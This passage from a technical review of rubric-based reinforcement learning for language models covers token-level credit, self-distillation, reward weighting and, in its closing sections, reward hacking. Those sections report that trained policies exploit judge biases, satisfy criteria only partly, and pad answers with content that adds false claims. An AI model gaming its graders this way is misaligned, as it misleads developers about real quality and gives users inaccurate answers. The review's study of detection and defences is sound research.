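In science, CoCA's answers were shorter than those from standard training in the second half of training and still scored higher. In medicine, its answers became much longer than those from standard training, which may explain some of its gain there, since a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion. But CoCA also did better on two multiple-choice tests where only the final answer counts, scoring 77.6 against 73.8 on MedQA and 54.4 against 51.6 on GPQA-Diamond.

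With Qwen3-4B as the policy, the gain was 4.1 points, but with Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model from a different developer, it was only 1.3. Over three training runs with Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation of the average score was about 0.2 points, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the main result.

Zhu and colleagues also checked the weights directly. For 1,000 pairs of a criterion and an output, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked the words in the output that expressed or supported the criterion, and the researchers reviewed a fifth of its work. The average divergence was higher on the marked words than on the rest in 98.8% of the pairs, and at least twice as high in 47% of the medical pairs and 62% of the scientific ones. The weights therefore tend to be higher on the relevant words, but they are not precise.

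### Learning to imitate oneself with the rubric in view

A rubric can also guide training without verdicts. In on-policy self-distillation, the policy writes an output from the ordinary prompt. A copy of the same model, the teacher, is then given that output with the rubric added to the prompt, and computes the probability of every possible next token at each position. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the policy learns to write as it would with the rubric in its prompt.

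A teacher can indicate which tokens the policy should have written, whereas a negative advantage only makes the sampled tokens less likely. If the rubric for the fraction problem states that the answer is 14, the teacher should give 14 a high probability in the place where the policy wrote 7. The method also needs no judge, and because it works from a single output, it can still train the policy when all outputs in a group have the same score.

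Gu and colleagues (2026) proposed this kind of training with rubrics. Hübotter and colleagues (2026) developed a related method in which the teacher receives successful attempts at the task and feedback from the environment, such as the result of an action. Some researchers use imitation as the only training signal, and others add it to reinforcement learning.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, imitation alone lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 55.3 to 50.4. Adding imitation to standard rubric training gave 56.7, compared with 60.3 for standard training alone. The combination also did worse than standard training with Qwen3-4B and Olmo 3.

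They argue that this happens because the teacher's probabilities don't depend on which criteria the output met. Moving the policy towards a better teacher can even lower the reward, which they prove with an example in which the policy chooses between three tokens.

| | Reward | Policy's probability | Teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best token | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Middling token | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
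| Worst token | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The teacher's expected reward is 0.325 and the policy's is 0.275, so the teacher is better. A small step of imitation raises or lowers each probability according to the ratio between the teacher's and the policy's. The best token has a ratio of 6 but is so rare that raising it adds little. The middling token has a ratio of 1/9 and is common, so the policy loses a lot of reward there, and some of the lost probability goes to the worst token. In general, to a first approximation, the change in expected reward is

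ΔJ ≈ η · Cov(R, log(q/p))

Here η is the step size, R is a token's reward, q and p are the teacher's and the policy's probabilities, and the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. In the example, the covariance is about −0.19, so a step of 0.1 lowers the reward from 0.275 to about 0.257.

The result applies to small steps with a fixed teacher. If the policy in the example kept going until it matched the teacher exactly, its reward would fall to about 0.23 halfway and then rise to 0.325. The theorem shows that imitation can lower the reward, but not that it always does or that this is what went wrong in the experiments. Zhu and colleagues call it only a plausible explanation.

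They also compared the direction in which imitation pushed a token with the direction implied by the criterion's credit. The two conflicted in up to 49% of cases, about as often as unrelated directions would. This supports the view that the teacher's preferences carried little information about which criteria the output had met. However, the researchers chose the weight of the imitation term by comparing the sizes of the two gradients, and another weight might have done less harm.

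### Rubrics that an agent writes for itself

*Using Experience Twice* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for self-distillation. Its method, ORSD, trains agents on multi-step tasks and keeps the outcome reward as the main signal.

For each task, the policy makes eight attempts. It then reads all eight, without being told which succeeded, and writes four candidate rubrics of five to eight criteria each. For an online shopping task, a criterion might be to check that the price is under $30 before buying. A separate model scores every attempt on every criterion, and ORSD keeps the rubric whose scores have the highest rank correlation with the actual rewards. Because the policy writes new rubrics throughout training, they can cover mistakes it has only recently begun to make.

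The software then computes the probability of each token that the policy wrote, with and without the chosen rubric in the prompt, and adjusts the token's advantage:

Aₜ = A + α · log(pₜ with the rubric / pₜ without it)

A is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole attempt, and α is 0.01. If the rubric makes a token three times as likely, the token's advantage rises by 0.011. A is typically around 1 in size, so the adjustment for any one token is usually tiny by comparison, and the outcome still determines the sign of most advantages.

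The table shows the share of tasks completed in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a simulated household.

| Policy and task | GRPO | ORSD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 55.4% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 66.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ALFWorld | 53.9% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 74.1% | 77.4% |

These gains are large for such a small adjustment. The choice of rubric mattered. On WebShop, picking one of the four candidates at random gave 59.6% and 69.9%, and using rubrics that the policy wrote once, before training, gave 58.2% and 72.3%.

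*Using Experience Twice* also reports another team's results for self-distillation without these safeguards. For Qwen3-1.7B on ALFWorld, imitation alone reached 14.1%, and GRPO with an added imitation term reached 32.0%. That team may have tested under different conditions, but the pattern matches what Zhu and colleagues found. ORSD avoids the problem, perhaps because it only adjusts an outcome-based advantage and has no separate objective of matching the teacher.

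However, one of Zhu and colleagues' tests counts against the quantity that ORSD uses, which is the change in the log-probability of the token actually written. When they used it in place of CoCA's divergence, the average fell from 64.5 to 54.2, below the untrained model. Both results could be right, because the test used this quantity to decide where to put a criterion's credit, while ORSD adds a small multiple of it to the advantage. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that ORSD picks a rubric because it separates good attempts from bad ones, which doesn't guarantee that it identifies the right decisions within an attempt.

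### How far the results can be trusted

Nearly all of these comparisons come from the team that proposed the winning method. Zhu and colleagues retrained the other methods themselves under equal conditions, but they had more reason to tune their own. They didn't include RTT, so CoCA and RTT haven't been compared on the same tasks.

The policies in the experiments with token credit had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models might gain less if they already learn well from total scores. They might also gain more, because CoCA and ORSD rely on the policy to interpret the criteria it is given. CoCA's gains were about the same for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and much smaller for Olmo 3, so they don't settle the question.

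The heavy use of LLM judges is a more serious problem. If a judge is biased, for example towards confident answers, a policy trained on its verdicts will score well when the same judge tests it. Zhu and colleagues had a second judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, score the same outputs, and CoCA's lead over standard rubric training shrank from 4.2 points to 3.4. Most of the lead therefore doesn't depend on the particular judge, but two language models can share a bias, and no people rated these outputs. Tests that a program can score, such as IFEval, avoid the problem but cover only simple requirements.

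When a judge gives a wrong verdict, concentrated token weights may put most of its effect on a few words that were correct, whereas uniform weights slightly change the probability of every token.

### Criteria that belong to no particular token

Some criteria don't concern any particular words. If an answer of 150 words exceeds a limit of 100, the developer could blame the last 50 words, but removing any other 50 would also have met the limit. An omission is even harder to assign to tokens, because the missing content has no tokens in the output.

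*Rubrics to Tokens* includes several such examples. For the instruction to write only in capitals, the discriminator gives every token a high relevance, even in an output where only one phrase is in lower case. For the instruction not to use the word "ride", it marks no tokens as relevant in an output that obeys. In another example, an output begins with "Answer:" instead of the required "My Answer:", and the discriminator gives every token a low relevance, although the error is at the start of the output.

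RTT's normalisation can make this worse. Suppose an output is in capitals and the discriminator gives every token a relevance between 0.97 and 0.99. These differences mean nothing, but dividing by their standard deviation makes them as large as the differences for a criterion with a clear location. The researchers expect uniform relevance to cancel out, but under their formula it does so only if the scores are exactly equal.

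CoCA may handle omissions better. If a medical answer ends without advice on when to see a doctor, adding the criterion that asks for it to the prompt should change the probabilities at the point where the advice could have begun, including the probability that the answer ends there. CoCA would then penalise the policy most for stopping too early. Zhu and colleagues' check with GPT-6 Astra doesn't test this, because the model marked only words that were present in the answer.

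For a criterion that applies equally to the whole text, such as tone, it is probably best to give every token the same credit. CoCA does this automatically when a criterion changes the predictions by about the same amount at every token, because the weights are then all close to 1.

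## Controlling a model by weighting separate judgements

Dou claims that fine-grained evaluation improves controllability. This depends on whether a developer can change the weight of one judgement and predict how much one property of the model's outputs will change, while the others stay about the same. Control during training fixes one balance of properties for every user, and changing it requires another training run. Users can each choose their own balance without retraining if the model allows control at the time of use, for example through a number in the prompt.

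### Changing one weight

Wu and colleagues tested control during training in their question-answering task. They kept the weight for facts at 0.5 and the weight for completeness at 0.3, and trained policies with three different weights for relevance.

| Relevance weight | Parts of sentences with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
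| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 109.6 |

The lengths are probably in tokens rather than words, because the policy's answers averaged 96.7 before reinforcement learning, while the human answers it first learned from average about 65 words.

A higher relevance weight made the answers more relevant, but also shorter, less complete and less accurate. For a test question about when the French joined the American Revolution, the policy trained with a weight of 0.4 copied three sentences from the source passages. With 0.3 it added a sentence about Britain declaring war in 1778, and with 0.2 that sentence also named two treaties. The relevance reward penalises such background, while the other two rewards favour it.

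The direction of the effect was fairly reliable. Wu and colleagues read 30 examples, and 24 fitted the pattern. The size was harder to predict. Lowering the weight from 0.4 to 0.3 added 24 to the average length, but lowering it to 0.2 added only 11 more. The figures may also overstate how much the answers changed, because the same reward models supplied both the rewards and the scores in the table.

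Wu and colleagues also removed each reward in turn. These results come from a different set of questions.

| Rewards used | No relevance error | No factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 101.8 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179.3 |
| Without facts | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78.1 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 93.9 |

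The policy copied large parts of the passages when the researchers removed the relevance reward. Without the factual reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up. Its answers also became less complete, by a larger margin than when the researchers removed the completeness reward itself. A developer who wants more complete answers might therefore do better to raise the weight on the factual reward than the weight on the completeness reward.

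Each of the three weights clearly affects more than one property of the answers at once. In this experiment, changing the weights mostly moved answers along a single scale from short and direct to long and thorough.

### Ratings in the prompt and rules with fitted weights

The best-known early method for controlling a model at the time of use is SteerLM, which Dong, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2023. They trained one model to predict ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and humour, and used it to label a large collection of responses. They then trained a language model to write each response given the prompt and the response's ratings. A user can ask for high helpfulness and low humour by writing those ratings into the prompt. However, the model also learns whatever usually accompanies a rating. If helpful responses in the data are mostly long, asking for more helpfulness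 will probably also make responses longer.

Developers can also use HelpSteer2's five ratings during training. A reward model predicts all five for a new output, and the developer adds them up with chosen weights. Verbosity can have a negative weight, so that the policy doesn't earn reward just by writing more.

Haoxiang Wang and colleagues (2024) used a small network to set such weights for each prompt. Their reward model is first trained to predict many separate ratings. The small network is then trained to weight those ratings so that the totals agree with people's preferences between outputs. Safety can therefore get more weight for a question about a dangerous chemical than for a request for a poem. The weights make it easier to see why an output got its score, but the developer has less direct control because they are learned from the preference data.

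Mu and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used rules to control how a model responds to unsafe requests. Each rule is a short statement about the output, such as "contains an apology" or "is judgemental towards the user", and a language model estimates the probability that it is true. The total reward is

R = R₀ + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

R₀ is the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness, φᵢ is the probability for rule i, and wᵢ is its weight. To fit the weights, the researchers used responses whose correct order they knew, for example a brief, polite refusal above one that lectures the user. For each pair, the fitting procedure minimises

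max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

This is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. Suppose R₀ is 2.0 for the lecture and 1.5 for the polite refusal, and only the lecture is judgemental. The weight for "is judgemental" then has to be −1.5 or lower. The weight corrects a mistake in the helpfulness score and doesn't measure how bad it is to lecture people. A developer who replaces the helpfulness model has to fit the weights again.

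Chen and colleagues classify these rules as an atomic rubric, and later work on rubrics also addresses how to choose weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes a method in which a language model compares every pair of criteria for importance, which takes 190 comparisons for a rubric with 20 criteria. Software then checks the comparisons for contradictions and converts them into weights. Training Qwen2.5-3B with these weights improved its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, by 40.9% over the untrained model, compared with 14.1% for equal weights.

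Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, mention two successors to SteerLM. Panacea trains one model to adapt to different sets of preferences, and a method by Lu and colleagues puts several reward signals in the prompt so that a user can change the balance later. Lan, Xiong and colleagues point out that such methods usually assume a fixed list of objectives, whereas the criteria in a rubric change from prompt to prompt.

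### Trade-offs that no weights can select

A weighted sum can't produce every balance that a developer might want. Suppose a policy can answer a question in three styles, with these invented scores:

| Style | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Thorough | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Let relevance have weight w and completeness 1 − w. The balanced answer always totals 0.55. The direct answer totals 0.2 + 0.8w, which is more than 0.55 when w is above about 0.44. The thorough answer totals 1 − 0.8w, which is more than 0.55 when w is below about 0.56. For every w, at least one of these two answers outscores the balanced one, so no choice of weights makes the balanced style score highest, even if the developer wants every answer to score at least 0.5 on both relevance and completeness.

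A policy that chose between the direct and thorough styles by tossing a coin would average 0.6 on both criteria, which is higher than the balanced style scores. This could be used to defend weighted sums, but every reader would still get an answer that was either incomplete or padded.

If the balanced style scored 0.65 on both criteria, it would win for any w between 0.44 and 0.56. At either end of that range, a tiny change in w would switch the best policy to another style. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model makes these switches more gradual. If the original model used the three styles equally often and the penalty had a weight of 0.1, the best policy at w = 0.5 would still choose the balanced style 23% of the time, even with its lower scores from the table.

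The developer can avoid the problem by using the lower of the two scores as the reward. The balanced answer then gets 0.55 and the other two get 0.2 each. DETECT's rule for ratings under 25 is a weaker version of this.

### Weights that change during training

Even a sensible set of weights may be partly wasted. Under GRPO, a criterion that every output in a group meets, or that every output fails, has no effect on how the outputs score relative to each other. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled groups of outputs from two models for 1,300 prompts. In each setting, every output in the group met 17% to 26% of the criteria, and none met another 20% to 33%. Together, these criteria held about half of the total weight. The importance people had assigned to a criterion was almost unrelated to how much the verdicts on it varied.

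The POW3R method multiplies each criterion's weight by a factor that depends on how much the verdicts vary across the group of outputs. Suppose a category has two criteria of equal weight, and all 16 outputs meet the first but only half meet the second. With the paper's settings, the factors move gradually towards 0.67 and 1.48, so the first criterion's share of the category falls from 50% to about 31%. The factors stay between 0.67 and 1.5, and each category keeps the same total weight, which preserves most of what the rubric's writers intended.

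The table shows scores on 500 difficult prompts from HealthBench. The balanced version gives every category the same weight but doesn't adapt.

| Policy | Before training | Fixed weights | Balanced categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R also did better on a set of tasks with images, where Qwen3-VL-4B reached a score of 48% at step 166 with POW3R and at step 581 with either version that used static weights. POW3R did less to increase the share of prompts that earned full marks. On HealthBench, Qwen3-8B earned full marks on 4.6% of prompts with POW3R and 4.8% with balanced categories.

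Tyagi and colleagues attribute the gains to a wider spread of rewards within each group. I doubt that this is the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example with two criteria, only the second criterion separates the outputs, so changing the weights would not change the advantages. POW3R makes a difference when several criteria have mixed verdicts or when it changes one category's influence relative to another's.

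A reward's influence therefore depends on how much it varies within a group as well as on its weight. If two rewards have equal weights but one varies four times as much, that one has four times the effect on the total. GDPO, another 2026 method, normalises each reward separately, which brings a reward's influence closer to its weight.

Other methods adapt the weights differently. DIVA, as described in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), weights each criterion by the variance of its verdicts instead of using human weights. *MetaRubric* (2026) moves weight towards kinds of criteria that the policy keeps failing. It pools criteria that play the same role, because errors on any single criterion are too rare to measure reliably. *Focal Reward* (2026) also changes only how the verdicts are combined into one number.

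Lan and colleagues sort the criteria into five groups (completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality) and train on one group at a time instead of on the overall sum. They used 4,000 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, and averaged the results of five runs.

| Policy | Weighted sum | Alternating groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
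| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

They argue theoretically that a weighted sum varies less than its parts. With five equally weighted groups and correlations of at most 0.3, for example, the variance of the sum is at most 44% of a single group's. They measured 0.10 for the sum and 0.16 to 0.20 for the groups. But their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a smaller spread alone doesn't weaken the training signal. Alternating also gives each group the same amount of training, however many points it has in the rubric. Tyagi and colleagues gained 0.8 to 1.7 points just by balancing the categories, so part of the benefit of alternating may come from giving the groups equal training.

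The order of the groups affected the result. For Qwen3-4B, trying out each group on 30% of the data before every stage raised the score from 0.712 to 0.746 and made training about 30% longer. The search used every group three times, so the gain came from the order alone. This makes alternating harder to control than a weighted sum in one respect, because nobody can predict the final policy's balance from the order of the groups.

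### Gaming the judge

Weighting separate judgements gives a developer control over a model only if each judgement measures what the developer thinks it measures. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. The noise tends to average out over many outputs, but a policy can keep raising its reward by exploiting the biases.

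Explicit criteria might make gaming easier, because the policy is trained against the same fixed targets repeatedly, but they might also make it easier to notice, because a developer can check each verdict. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. They then used three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to check the verdicts.

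Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly satisfied according to the policy's training judge were rejected by all three checkers. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

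Because the verdicts were separate, Mahmoud and colleagues could also find out how the judges went wrong, which a single score for each answer would not have shown. In 36% of some 53,000 mistakes, the judge accepted an output that met only part of a criterion. If the grocery sentence had to mention inflation, supply chains and energy, for example, the judge might accept a version that left out energy. In 35%, the output only implied what the criterion required or didn't support it, and in 29% it contained only something related. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes.

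This supports the idea that explicit criteria make gaming easier to diagnose. It doesn't show whether they make gaming more or less common, because the main comparison has no policy trained on a holistic score from the same judge. Earlier work on ordinary reward models also found that the measured reward keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall.

The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled outputs, and measured how much less probable those outputs became without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three checkers' scores peaked. The training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't signal when to stop.

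### Gaming the rubric

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checkers compare the original model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge. The checkers preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 higher than the original model on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

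The same properties traded off against each other when Wu and colleagues changed the relevance weight. Here the imbalance came from the rubrics, in which 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on whether the content was true or on leaving something out. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. The answers became longer and made more false claims.

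No people compared these answers, so the checkers' preference for shorter answers may be partly a bias. But the increase in false claims is a fault whatever length a reader prefers. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once and describe the link with the rubrics' weights as a correlation.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to add criteria that penalise known tricks. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, He and colleagues (2025) saw models write long evaluations of their own answers to get higher scores from the judge, and proposed criteria against this. Such criteria only work against tricks that somebody has already noticed, so *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to find and repair weaknesses in a rubric before training begins.

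Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no criterion contributes to the reward at every step. They score all outputs to the same prompt with the same reduced rubric to keep the comparison fair. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o mini as the judge, then tested it on separate questions using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

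| Criteria left out | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

With the full rubric, the training judge's medical score rose to 72% while the stronger judge's score fell from its peak. Leaving out criteria (dropout) slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given 67.5, about ten points more than the best late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

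Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric lists clear language twice and each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's scores further.

*Rubric Dropout* tested POW3R in the same medical set-up, and it did worse than ordinary rubric training. This is notable because Tyagi, who led the work on POW3R, also co-wrote *Rubric Dropout*. POW3R's own tests used GPT-5.4-nano for training and the closely related GPT-5.4-mini for scoring, which may have hidden some gaming. Putting more weight on the criteria where outputs differ could also speed up gaming, if the outputs differ because only some of them use a trick.

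*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to write stories and adds a new criterion to the rubric every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria the newest has a weight of 0.5 and the other four have 0.125 each. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in pairs, and a story's reward on a criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. Since the other stories improve too, the policy can't reach the maximum reward and stay there.

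For Qwen3-4B, this gave a win rate of 73.9% against the original model on a fiction test, compared with 57.5% for training on a fixed rubric with absolute scores. People preferred the new policy's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons, one of the few results here that don't depend on an LLM judge. On a second writing test, the method scored only slightly higher than the fixed rubric, 80.9 to 80.3. The method changes both the schedule and the form of the judgements, so these figures alone don't show which change helped.

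None of these defences directly corrects a rubric that mostly rewards adding content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to criteria about what an answer should avoid, or writing more such criteria, but leave this to future work. Too much weight on these criteria would instead reward leaving content out, because an empty answer contains no false claims and nothing irrelevant.
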